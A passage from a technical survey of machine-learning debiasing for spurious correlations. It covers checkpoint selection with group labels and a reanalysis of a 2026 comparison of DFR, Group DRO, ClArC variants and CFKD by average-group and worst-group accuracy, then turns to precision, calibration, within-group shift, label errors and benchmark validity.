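|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 77.1 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 82.1 |
| Subsampling | 80.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 86.1 |
| Upsampling | 77.7 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 87.2 |
| Selective mixup | 80.1 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 89.4 |

These results come from the version of GIC whose second dataset has class labels. When the version without class labels is also included, labelled stopping raised WGA by an average of 6.4 points for Group DRO and 3.4 points for subsampling. Subsampling again depends least on when training stops. Average accuracy sometimes fell, for example from 92.6% to 89.6% with selective mixup on Waterbirds.

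Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, compared three stopping criteria for one method, CoBalT. CoBalT splits images into regions, clusters them into recurring "concepts" such as trees or water, and samples the training images so that concepts, and the classes within each concept, appear more evenly. Each combination of class and concept also serves as an inferred group for calculating worst-group accuracy.

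| Stopping criterion | Coloured digits, WGA | Waterbirds, WGA | CelebA, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA on labelled groups | 79.0 ± 4.3 | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 88.0 ± 2.5 |
| WGA on inferred groups | 73.5 ± 2.1 | 89.0 ± 1.6 | 89.2 ± 1.2 |
| Average accuracy | 74.5 ± 2.0 | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 81.1 ± 2.7 |

On CelebA, stopping by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy by 6.9 points and raises average accuracy by half a point, compared with stopping by labelled groups. Stopping by inferred groups does as well as stopping by labelled ones on this dataset. On Waterbirds, stopping by average accuracy works well enough, probably partly because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. On the coloured digits, both criteria that don't use group labels appear to lose about five points, but the spread is about as large.

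Other methods fared much worse on CelebA without labelled stopping. Arefin and colleagues list JTT at 81.5% with it and 40.6% without it. Learning from Failure, which trains a second network mainly on examples that are hard for a first one, drops from 77.2% to 24.4%. Without labelled stopping, both methods are below the 47.7% listed for ERM. These figures need some caution because they come from other papers, and because the average accuracies beside them are the same to within 0.1 points with and without labelled stopping, which would be surprising if the checkpoints were different.

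JTT also requires a decision about when to stop training its first-stage model. Training has to stop before the model memorises the minority examples, because JTT infers the groups from the model's errors, and a model that gets every training image right makes none. Idrissi and colleagues tried 40, 50 and 60 epochs for this stage on Waterbirds, and 1, 5 and 10 on CelebA, and chose between them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

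*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids this choice by training the first model to convergence. By then, loss no longer separates memorised examples from those that follow the spurious correlation, but the same small change to every input flips the model's predictions on memorised examples far more often. Rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised WGA on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. The procedure achieved about four fifths of the gain from true group labels without using group labels at any stage. The result is for one dataset, whose spurious correlation is unusually strong.

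### Does the gain belong to the method or to the labels?

If a method beats ERM only at a checkpoint chosen with group labels, one could argue that the gain came from the labels, because they provide information about the worst group that ERM did not receive. One could reply that every training method needs a stopping rule, and that labels can only be used to select a good checkpoint if the method has produced one.

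The CelebA results of Sagawa and colleagues allow a partial test. Starting from ERM with standard training, tuning by validation WGA adds 6.7 points. Switching to Group DRO without such tuning adds nothing. Doing both adds 47.8 points. The gain depends on the combination, so there is no sensible way to divide it into a share for the method and a share for the labels. (The tuning covered the weight penalty as well as the stopping epoch.)

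Group DRO also reached 88.3% on CelebA after a fixed single epoch, with no comparison of checkpoints within that run. A good fixed training length can therefore replace using labels to decide when to stop, if it is known in advance. That length does not transfer easily between settings. The best CelebA run of Idrissi and colleagues, which used a different batch size and learning rate, stopped at epoch 15.

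For a user with group labels for validation, the relevant baselines are ERM and simple balancing under the same labelled stopping rule, and methods such as DFR that train on those labels. For a user without group labels, only results without labelled stopping are relevant, and GIC keeps most of its advantage in those. With selective mixup on Waterbirds, it reaches 80.1% without early stopping, compared with the 62.6% that Han and Zou list for ERM, so it keeps about three quarters of its gain. If the figures for JTT on CelebA are right, JTT loses all of its gain without labelled stopping.

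### Reporting the stopping rule

A paper should plot the accuracy on each group over the whole run, for both training and validation data. These curves show whether WGA rose to a plateau or only peaked briefly, and whether the worst group changed during training. If a paper averages curves over several runs, it should also show the individual runs, because averaging flattens peaks that occur at different epochs and makes a method look more stable than it is.

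Researchers should report test accuracy on every group for both the selected checkpoint and the final one, so that readers can calculate AGA and WGA. This comparison is informative only if they fix the length of the run in advance, since otherwise they can choose the "final" checkpoint too. They also should not use the test set to select a checkpoint, because the highest test WGA among hundreds of checkpoints is partly luck.

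A paper needs to describe its stopping rule in enough detail for someone else to apply it. That includes the criterion, how often the researchers calculated it, the maximum length of training, and any separate rule for a first stage. If some methods discard data, training length is easier to compare in updates or examples seen than in epochs.

Readers also need to know how many validation examples the smallest group has. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning by WGA would be noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set. For Waterbirds, such a set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land. If the true accuracy for that group were 80%, the standard error would be almost 11 points, larger than most of the differences between checkpoints that the rule is meant to detect.

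## Reading one published comparison by both criteria

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five debiasing methods on nine versions of five image datasets. Most of their validation sets had only two images in each minority group. They report both average-group and worst-group accuracy for every model, so readers can check which conclusions depend on the criterion.

### The datasets and the methods

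| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Images in the smallest test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 400 |
| Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark added to the photograph | 4,850 |
| Blond | Blond hair or not | Gender | 165 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or healthy tissue | Hospital, visible in the colour of the image | 1,700 |
| Follicles | Early or later growth stage of a follicle in a rat's ovary | Size of the follicle | Not stated |

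The first four datasets each come in the symmetric version (two minority groups) and the asymmetric version (one) described earlier. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, including 8 training and 2 validation images from each minority group. Delzer and Bender used Follicles unchanged. It has 1,507 images, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

For each of the nine versions, they trained one network by ERM and kept the checkpoint with the highest sample-average validation accuracy. All five methods then tried to correct this same network:

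- DFR retrains the last layer on a balanced sample of the training images, which has 32 images in every version except Follicles.
- Group DRO continues training all the layers, on the full training set.
- P-ClArC, from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), finds the direction in the network's internal features that separates images with the spurious attribute from images without it, and removes all differences along that direction.
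- RR-ClArC, from *From Hope to Safety* (2023), uses the same kind of direction but fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along it.
- CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation), from *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), alters images until the network changes its prediction, asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too, and adds the images whose class has not changed to the training data under their original label.

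(Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioners. The last three methods come from research on explaining what a model's decisions depend on.)

In Smiling, for example, a bold watermark usually appears with a smile. If the network relies on the watermark, CFKD can change its prediction for a serious face to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the altered image becomes a new training example for one of the minority groups, serious faces with bold watermarks.

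### The choice of AGA as the main measure

Delzer and Bender made AGA their main measure because they regard no group as more important than another, so they count a higher AGA as an improvement even when WGA falls. They report WGA so that readers can see when this happens. They also argue that AGA should remain the main measure because they selected the models by validation AGA. This keeps selection and evaluation consistent, but it is not a reason to prefer AGA, since they could have made the same argument for WGA if they had selected by WGA.

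The tiny validation sets are a better reason to select models by AGA. A group with two images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so selecting by WGA would leave many models tied. AGA also changes with accuracy on the majority groups, which can break the ties.

However, each minority image still affects validation AGA far more than each majority image. In the symmetric versions, one more correct image in a minority group raises AGA by 12.5 points, while one more in a majority group, which has 98 validation images, raises it by about 0.26 points. A model that gets one extra minority image right can therefore make 48 extra mistakes on the majority groups and still have a higher AGA.

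### The models before correction

On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network had a sample-average validation accuracy of 97.5%. On the test set, its average-group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. The network had learned to classify the background. A rule that uses only the background would score 98% on the validation set, because the background indicates the wrong class in 4 of the 200 images.

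Validation AGA was 49.7% and validation WGA was zero. Together with the overall validation accuracy of 97.5%, these figures imply that the network misclassified all four minority images and only one of the other 196. Anyone who checked the validation group accuracies would have seen the failure, even with so few images.

On symmetric Camelyon17, the same check was less accurate. The network got 198 of the 200 validation images right, but it misclassified both images in one minority group. It happened to get both images in the other minority group right, so validation AGA was 75.0%. Test AGA was only 55.3%, and test WGA was 9.2%.

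As expected, AGA was higher in the asymmetric version of each dataset, where only one minority group lowers the average. On Smiling, the asymmetric version had higher AGA (59.4% against 51.3%) but lower WGA (1.0% against 7.3%).

Seven of the nine networks classified every training image correctly, so even per-group training accuracy did not reveal the problem. The lack of training errors also made these networks harder to correct, because DFR and Group DRO both learn from such errors.

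### Results by both criteria

The table gives test AGA and then test WGA for each model. Methods that need group labels used the true labels. Bold marks the highest AGA and the highest WGA in each row.

| Dataset version | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | **94.5** / **88.3** |
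| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | **92.4** / **81.0** | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | **79.6** / **51.2** |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | **86.6** / **84.4** |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / **55.8** | **79.1** / 52.1 |
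| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | **87.2** / **67.9** |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | **81.3** / **68.7** | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | **81.8** / 60.5 | 81.0 / **75.6** | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / **70.8** | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | **83.9** / 66.7 |
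| Mean of the nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | **84.1** / **63.4** |

The two criteria mostly agree. Of the 45 corrected models, 40 beat the uncorrected network on both. On six of the nine versions, the same method has the highest AGA and the highest WGA. Comparing the methods two at a time within each version gives 90 pairs. In 16 of them, the method with the higher AGA has the lower WGA, and another six pairs tie on WGA.

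The next table shows the clearest disagreements. Its last column is the mean accuracy on the three groups other than the worst, calculated from AGA and WGA.

| Dataset version | Model | AGA | WGA | Mean of the other three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Group DRO | 61.3 | 50.3 | 65.0 |
| | P-ClArC | 78.6 | 37.3 | 92.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Uncorrected | 51.3 | 7.3 | 66.0 |
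| | Group DRO | 56.3 | 4.8 | 73.5 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Uncorrected | 75.4 | 42.1 | 86.5 |
| | CFKD | 75.4 | 36.2 | 88.5 |
| | RR-ClArC | 75.1 | 54.9 | 81.8 |
| | DFR | 81.8 | 60.5 | 88.9 |
| | Group DRO | 81.0 | 75.6 | 82.8 |

On symmetric Squares, P-ClArC leads Group DRO by 17.3 points on AGA but trails it by 13.0 on WGA. Group DRO has the higher WGA only because it is mediocre on every group. Delzer and Bender plotted how the corrected networks classify every combination of square and background brightness. The plots show that Group DRO raised accuracy on the minority groups partly by lowering it on the majority groups, which P-ClArC did not do. Few users would choose the Group DRO model here, even though its WGA is higher.

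On asymmetric Camelyon17, the case for WGA is stronger. DFR has the highest AGA, but Group DRO is less than a point behind it and 15.1 points ahead on the worst group. By AGA alone, CFKD and RR-ClArC both seem to have done almost nothing to the network. In fact, CFKD lowered the worst group's accuracy by 5.9 points, and RR-ClArC raised it by 12.8 points while losing 4.7 on average elsewhere. (The worst group may not be the same one in every model, since the published results do not identify it.)

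On symmetric Smiling, Group DRO raised AGA by 5.0 points while WGA fell by 2.5. With 4,850 test images in each group, sampling error in the test set is too small to explain the fall. But both figures for Group DRO come from a single trained model, and a repeat of this experiment gave a very different WGA.

#### Differences of a few images

Some of the changes in rank depend on very few test images. Every WGA for Blond corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 165, the size of the smallest test group. On symmetric Blond, RR-ClArC got 92 of these images right and CFKD got 86, so a difference of six images changes the winner. Delzer and Bender use DFR on this dataset as their example of a method that raises AGA while lowering WGA, but its WGA drops only from 38.2% to 35.8%, a difference of four images.

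The same applies to Follicles, where DFR has the highest WGA at 70.8% and the other four methods tie at 66.7%. These accuracies match 17 and 16 correct answers out of 24, so DFR's lead may come from a single image.

### Conclusions under both criteria

CFKD has the highest mean AGA and mean WGA over the nine versions, RR-ClArC has the second highest, and DFR has the lowest. P-ClArC is the only method that improved on the uncorrected network by both criteria on every version, although its WGA gain on symmetric Blond amounts to one image.

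CFKD has a higher AGA than RR-ClArC on seven of the nine versions, but a higher WGA on only four. RR-ClArC has the higher WGA on another four, and the two tie on Follicles. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD ranks second by AGA but fourth by WGA. Its accuracy there is 45.9% on the worst group and averages 89.6% on the other three.

Delzer and Bender conclude that the three explanation-based methods generally outperform DFR and Group DRO. This holds for CFKD and RR-ClArC by either criterion. For P-ClArC, it depends on the criterion, because its mean AGA is 3.9 points above Group DRO's but its mean WGA is 0.4 points below. P-ClArC and Group DRO rank in opposite orders by AGA and WGA on six of the nine versions, and on three of those six, their AGAs differ by half a point or less.

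### The repeat with estimated labels

Delzer and Bender repeated part of the comparison with group labels estimated using SpRAy. This procedure computes heat maps showing which parts of each image influenced the network's decision, then clusters similar heat maps. Automatic clustering rarely worked, so they mostly marked out the clusters by hand. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine versions, including both versions of Blond.

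They intended this experiment to test how much label errors matter. It also indicates how stable the disagreements between AGA and WGA are.

| Dataset version | Method | AGA / WGA, true labels | AGA / WGA, estimated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Group DRO | 61.3 / 50.3 | 64.2 / 49.0 |
| | P-ClArC | 78.6 / 37.3 | 76.1 / 39.7 |
| | RR-ClArC | 79.6 / 53.6 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Group DRO | 56.3 / 4.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 |
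| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Group DRO | 81.0 / 75.6 | 77.0 / 38.6 |
| | RR-ClArC | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.8 / 34.7 |

The two criteria again disagree over P-ClArC and Group DRO on symmetric Squares, with gaps of similar size, but the disagreement on symmetric Smiling disappears. With less accurate labels, Group DRO's WGA rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, while its AGA rose by only 3.3 points. On asymmetric Camelyon17, RR-ClArC's gain in WGA became a loss, possibly because many of the estimated labels were wrong.

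For RR-ClArC on symmetric Squares, the estimated labels differed from the true ones for only about three of the 1,000 images, yet AGA changed by 7.2 points and WGA by 21.6. Wrong labels cannot explain these results. Delzer and Bender had selected a different model from those in the search, and it happened to be better.

### How two images per group decided the selection

P-ClArC removes the unwanted direction at a chosen layer of the network. On asymmetric Blond, test AGA was highest with removal at the sixth layer, but validation AGA was highest at the first, so Delzer and Bender selected a worse model. On both versions of Squares, where two images can represent a group reasonably well, validation and test AGA peaked at the same layer.

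Follicles has more than two validation images in each minority group, but selection failed there too. The model with the highest validation AGA had a test AGA of 76.6%. Another model, which differed only in how it calculated the direction to remove, reached 81.1%. With that model, P-ClArC would have moved from last place to third among the five methods.

For RR-ClArC, Delzer and Bender also examined the 20 models with the highest validation AGA. On symmetric Squares, validation AGA was higher than test AGA but followed roughly the same trend. On symmetric Smiling with estimated labels, the two did not follow the same trend. The selected model had a test AGA of 57.0%, while the model ranked twelfth came close to the 68.7% reached with true labels. On Follicles with estimated labels, the selected model had a test AGA of 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected network.

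A short calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a model is right half the time on each of two minority groups, and the validation set has two images of each. The probability that it gets all four right is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^4=\tfrac1{16}$$

and the probability that at least one of 20 such models does so, if their errors are independent, is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{20}\approx 72.5\%$$

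If this lucky model makes no errors on the majority groups, its validation AGA is 100%, while its true AGA is 75%. A much better model that is right 90% of the time on both minority groups has a 34% chance of getting at least one of the four images wrong, which would lower its validation AGA by 12.5 points or more. With a single minority group, as in the asymmetric versions, a model has to classify only two images correctly, and at least one of 20 models would almost certainly do so.

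Real candidates are not independent, because they all start from the same network and tend to make the same errors, so there are fewer chances for a lucky result than the calculation assumes. However, the search for P-ClArC covered at least 52 combinations (13 positions in the network, two classes and two ways of calculating the direction), and each also required a choice of checkpoint.

Selecting by WGA would not have solved the problem, since a model that gets all four minority images right by luck does well on both criteria. The criteria differ when a model gets two of the four right. If it gets one right in each minority group, its validation WGA is 50%. If it gets both right in one group and neither in the other, its WGA is zero, but its AGA is the same as in the first case. WGA would therefore have favored the more even model, but that choice would have depended on a single image.

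Delzer and Bender suggest that Group DRO gave steadier results because it had few settings to search, which left fewer chances for a lucky choice. They tried only five strengths of weight penalty, but they also used validation AGA to choose among several hundred checkpoints per run, so lucky choices were still possible with Group DRO.

### Unequal conditions for the methods

Delzer and Bender selected the CFKD models by feedback accuracy instead of validation AGA, because CFKD works without group labels. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) defines feedback accuracy as the share of altered validation images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. It uses altered versions of all 200 validation images and doesn't depend on getting four particular images right. Part of CFKD's lead may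 therefore come from a more reliable selection criterion rather than better training.

The teacher also gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but in this comparison it was an oracle, a second network trained on data with equal numbers from every group. Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect group labels. But those labels covered only the 1,000 available images, while the oracle had learned the task from data without the spurious correlation. CFKD can also work without an oracle. In a separate test on Squares with a weaker correlation, a human teacher improved the network, though less than the oracle did, and a teacher that answered at random reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

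DFR had the opposite problem. Kirichenko had found that retraining the last layer works significantly better on held-out data than on images the network has already trained on. Delzer and Bender gave DFR only training images, because holding some back would have weakened the starting network for every method, and extra images would have given DFR an advantage. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed little. On Follicles, however, the network started with 81.6% accuracy on the 372 retraining images, and DFR came second by AGA and first by WGA.

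Another difference may have made this worse. Kirichenko discards the old last layer and trains a new one with a penalty that favours using few features, while Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the existing layer without a penalty. A new layer would not have started with a loss near zero, but it would still have had only eight images per group to learn from. The low scores for DFR are evidence about this variant under a severe shortage of data, not about DFR with a held-out set.

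Group DRO also started from networks that had mostly fitted their training images. Sagawa and colleagues had warned that this leaves the method little to correct. Delzer and Bender used a strong weight penalty to counter this, but did not compare the results with Group DRO trained from the beginning.

The comparison is not independent of CFKD's developers either, since Bender and Delzer are also listed first on the 2025 paper. That paper reports only AGA, on Follicles and the symmetric versions of the other four datasets. CFKD's five results are identical in both papers, and it ranks first on four of the five datasets by AGA but on only two by the WGA figures published in 2026. DFR's results changed between the papers. On symmetric Camelyon17, DFR raised the same starting AGA of 55.3% to 71.9% in the earlier paper but only to 63.2% in the later one, a difference larger than many of the gaps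 between methods.

Delzer and Bender trained only one starting network per dataset version, so their results do not show how much the rankings would vary with another random seed. For the four methods that use group labels, they reported the WGA of models chosen for their AGA. They did not repeat the selection by validation WGA, which might have led to different models. On asymmetric Smiling, for instance, P-ClArC's WGA of 14.3% could reflect a limit of the method or the use of AGA to choose the model.

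## Checking for failures that neither accuracy shows

Average-group accuracy (AGA) and worst-group accuracy (WGA) come from the same list of group accuracies, so both miss anything the list leaves out. The list does not show how often a model's positive predictions are right or whether its stated probabilities can be trusted. It also does not show changes inside a group, and it omits groups that nobody recorded.

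### Recall without precision

Every example in the group $(y,a)$ has the label $y$, so accuracy on the group is the share of those examples to which the model gives that label:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{(y,a)}=P(\hat y=y\mid y,a)$$

Accuracy within a group is recall for a class, restricted to one value of the attribute, as Yang and colleagues point out. Precision is the share of the examples assigned to a class that belong to it. It depends on how common the class is, which neither average-group accuracy nor worst-group accuracy takes into account.

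Suppose a model looks for a disease in X-rays from two hospitals, and 500 of 10,000 patients have the disease. The figures are invented.

| Group | Patients | Accuracy before debiasing | Accuracy after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, hospital A | 400 | 80 | 90 |
| Ill, hospital B | 100 | 50 | 85 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 4,500 | 97 | 88 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 5,000 | 99 | 90 |

Debiasing raises worst-group accuracy from 50% to 85% and average-group accuracy from 81.5% to 88.3%, but precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls from 66.7% to 30.0%. The original model finds 370 of the 500 cases and raises 185 false alarms. The debiased model finds 445 cases and raises 1,040 false alarms, which is more than 11 extra false alarms for each extra case found.

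Precision falls so far because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 19 to 1. With the same error rates but equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, it would fall only from 97.4% to 89.0%.

In a two-class task, WGA does put a floor under precision, but often a low one. If a share $\pi$ of the examples are positive and WGA is $w$, then the model finds at least a share $w$ of the positives and wrongly flags at most $1-w$ of the negatives, so

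$$\text{Precision}\;\ge\;\frac{\pi w}{\pi w+(1-\pi)(1-w)}$$

If 5% of examples are positive, even a worst-group accuracy of 95% guarantees a precision of only 50%. A hospital might accept that if a positive result leads to a cheap second test, but not if it leads to surgery.

### Precision and calibration in SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues compared WGA with other measures. AGA rises with WGA, but in their plots the lowest precision of any class fell roughly linearly as WGA rose. They call this alarming for critical uses such as medical diagnosis.

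In their detailed results, the direction depends on the dataset. The next table compares three methods, each with the settings that gave its highest test WGA. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, so lower is better. AUC depends only on how well the scores order the examples.

| Dataset | Method | WGA | Lowest class precision | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
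| CelebA | ERM | 62.6 | 76.4 | 3.3 | 98.4 |
| | Group DRO | 89.0 | 61.5 | 8.0 | 98.1 |
| | DFR | 90.4 | 63.2 | 8.9 | 97.9 |
| CheXpert | ERM | 50.2 | 37.6 | 8.6 | 84.8 |
| | Group DRO | 74.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 86.0 |
| | DFR | 71.7 | 27.6 | 39.5 | 85.5 |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.7 | 57.8 | 8.1 | 90.0 |
| | Group DRO | 70.6 | 49.6 | 12.2 | 88.8 |
| | DFR | 69.6 | 52.3 | 16.6 | 89.5 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1 | 60.7 | 12.9 | 91.0 |
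| | Group DRO | 78.6 | 70.9 | 9.1 | 95.5 |
| | DFR | 91.0 | 77.5 | 7.1 | 97.4 |

Group DRO and DFR raise WGA and lower precision on the first three datasets, but raise both on Waterbirds. Across all 19 methods in these results, the correlation between WGA and the lowest class precision is −0.58 on CelebA, −0.16 on CheXpert and +0.79 on Waterbirds. A single method, Learning from Failure, weakens the first two correlations because it did badly on both measures. Without it, the three correlations are −0.94, −0.72 and +0.80.

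AUC helps to explain the difference. On CelebA it barely changes, so Group DRO ranks the images about as well as ERM does and gets its higher WGA largely by predicting "blond" more readily. This is the threshold effect that Seo and Han measured. As a result, 38.5% of the people whom the Group DRO model labels blond are not blond. On Waterbirds, AUC rises, so Group DRO's scores separate the classes better. ERM also mistakes landbirds on water for waterbirds, and correcting those errors improves precision as well as WGA.

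Lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better, so a trade-off between calibration and worst-group accuracy (WGA) would appear as a positive correlation between ECE and WGA. The methods in the table show this trade-off on every dataset except Waterbirds, where ECE falls as WGA rises. Yang and colleagues also report a negative correlation for calibration and count it as a trade-off, although a negative correlation would mean that calibration improves with WGA.

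Training on rebalanced data can produce this effect. Suppose an X-ray looks equally typical of ill and healthy patients. If 5% of patients are ill, the right probability of illness is 5%, but a model trained on equal numbers of both will output 50%. Rescaling the probabilities to the true class proportions corrects this. However, the model then loses much of its gain in worst-group accuracy if it still predicts illness only above 50%, so it also needs a lower threshold.

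A low ECE does not show that the probabilities are right for every group, because ECE averages over all examples and a group that makes up 1% of them hardly affects it.

### When the examples inside a group change

WGA's guarantee over mixtures fails when the examples within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* describes experiments with such a change in one minority group in each of three datasets:

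- In CelebA, the blond men in the training set wear no glasses, and those in the test set all do.
- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl such as mallards and grebes in training, and seabirds such as albatrosses and gulls in the test.
- In a set of coloured digits, one group's images are upright in training and turned by 90 degrees in the test.

The table gives WGA on the original data, then on the changed data. The last column is average accuracy on CelebA, weighted by each group's share of the training set. Progressive data expansion starts from a small set with equal groups and adds training data in stages.

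| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1 → 65.9 | 90.6 → 91.7 | 89.3 → 59.8 | 92.6 → 92.4 |
| Selective mixup (LISA) | 73.3 → 42.9 | 89.2 → 79.1 | 89.3 → 60.6 | 92.4 → 92.1 |
| DFR | 59.8 → 28.0 | 90.2 → 89.2 | 80.7 → 50.3 | 90.6 → 90.5 |
| Progressive data expansion | 72.6 → 65.3 | 90.3 → 84.4 | 91.0 → 56.3 | 92.0 → 91.6 |
| The new method | 73.6 → 71.8 | 90.8 → 93.7 | 90.4 → 72.1 | 92.7 → 91.3 |

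Progressive data expansion had the highest WGA on the original CelebA, but its WGA fell the most after the change, by 34.7 percentage points. It then ranked second from last, although its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. Its weighted average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points because blond men are less than 1% of the training set. Its AGA would have fallen by about 9 points if accuracy on the other three groups had stayed the same.

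The new method extends Group DRO. During training, it shifts each example's internal features in the direction that raises the loss, by up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the size of the example's group. Smaller groups get larger shifts because their few training examples are less likely to represent new ones well. The method still lost 18.3 points on CelebA.

These tests are severe because that group's training data contains no images of the kind used for testing. Blond men with glasses are also rare in CelebA, so the changed test group is probably small. Changes that occur in practice would usually be milder.

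### Groups with wrong labels or none

Group DRO's WGA on Waterbirds rose when the minority group changed from waterfowl to seabirds, because the changed version of the dataset also corrected a labelling error. The original dataset labels three species of landbird (the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark) as waterbirds, so a model that recognises them correctly loses accuracy on a waterbird group. Correcting these labels, with no other change, raised Group DRO's WGA by 3.5 points to 94.1%. That gain is larger than the whole spread among the five methods on the original data. The switch to seabirds itself lowered Group DRO's WGA by 2.4 points.

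Errors in the attribute labels also distort both criteria, and they tend to make a biased model look better. Suppose we evaluate the invented classifier from the first section, with accuracies of 99%, 80%, 60% and 95%, on data with the Waterbirds training proportions. If 5% of the backgrounds are mislabeled, about 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land stay in their group, but about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water join them. About half of the images labeled as waterbirds on land are then easy images of waterbirds on water.

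| How the groups are drawn | AGA | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| By the true background | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| By the background, with 5% of labels wrong | 90.2 | 77.4 |
| By an attribute unrelated to the background or the model's errors | 95.6 | 93.2 |

On a test set where the backgrounds are equally common in each class, the same 5% of errors would raise worst-group accuracy only to 61.8% and leave average-group accuracy unchanged. The damage comes from the groups' unequal sizes.

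The last row shows the group accuracies when nobody has recorded the attribute that the model relies on. If an evaluator divides the birds by the brightness of the photograph, for example, and brightness is unrelated to background, each group contains the usual mix of backgrounds. The group accuracies then equal the class accuracies, so an evaluator can't tell from them that the model has only 60% accuracy on one group.

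Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, propose a way to find such attributes in text without human annotation:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
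3. A second test checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the true label is different.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of some examples while preserving their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier was relying on the pattern.
5. Each confirmed pattern, present or absent, is combined with each class to form groups, which DFR then uses for retraining.

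The fourth step matters because a classifier may ignore a pattern that is clearly associated with a label. On MultiNLI, nine of ten patterns passed this step for the language model BERT, but only six passed for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. On sentiment classification, none passed, and debiasing against the patterns anyway did not help. An association in the data is therefore a poor reason to define a group by itself.

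On CivilComments, DFR reached 70.1% WGA with these automatic groups, the same as with hand-labelled identities. However, Ravuru and Srivastava calculated that WGA over the 16 hand-labelled groups. So a program can replace the labels in training, but the evaluation still depended on someone having chosen the right groups.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Even with correct groups, a dataset may be a poor test of debiasing. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* sets three requirements for a benchmark. First, ERM must fail, meaning that its accuracy differs between groups. Second, different methods must get different WGAs. The researchers measure the first by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy over groups, and the second by the standard deviation of WGA over methods.

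The third requirement, convergent validity, is that a benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do and differently from dissimilar ones. Checking this requires a measure of similarity between benchmarks. The researchers argue that a spurious correlation makes a task harder when the attribute and the label often occur together, when the attribute is easy to learn, and when the label is hard to learn. Mutual information, which Yang and colleagues use, captures only the first of these. For example, if random noise replaced every background in Waterbirds, the recorded backgrounds would still correlate with the labels, but no network could use them.

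Their own statistic compares two models on the worst test group:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

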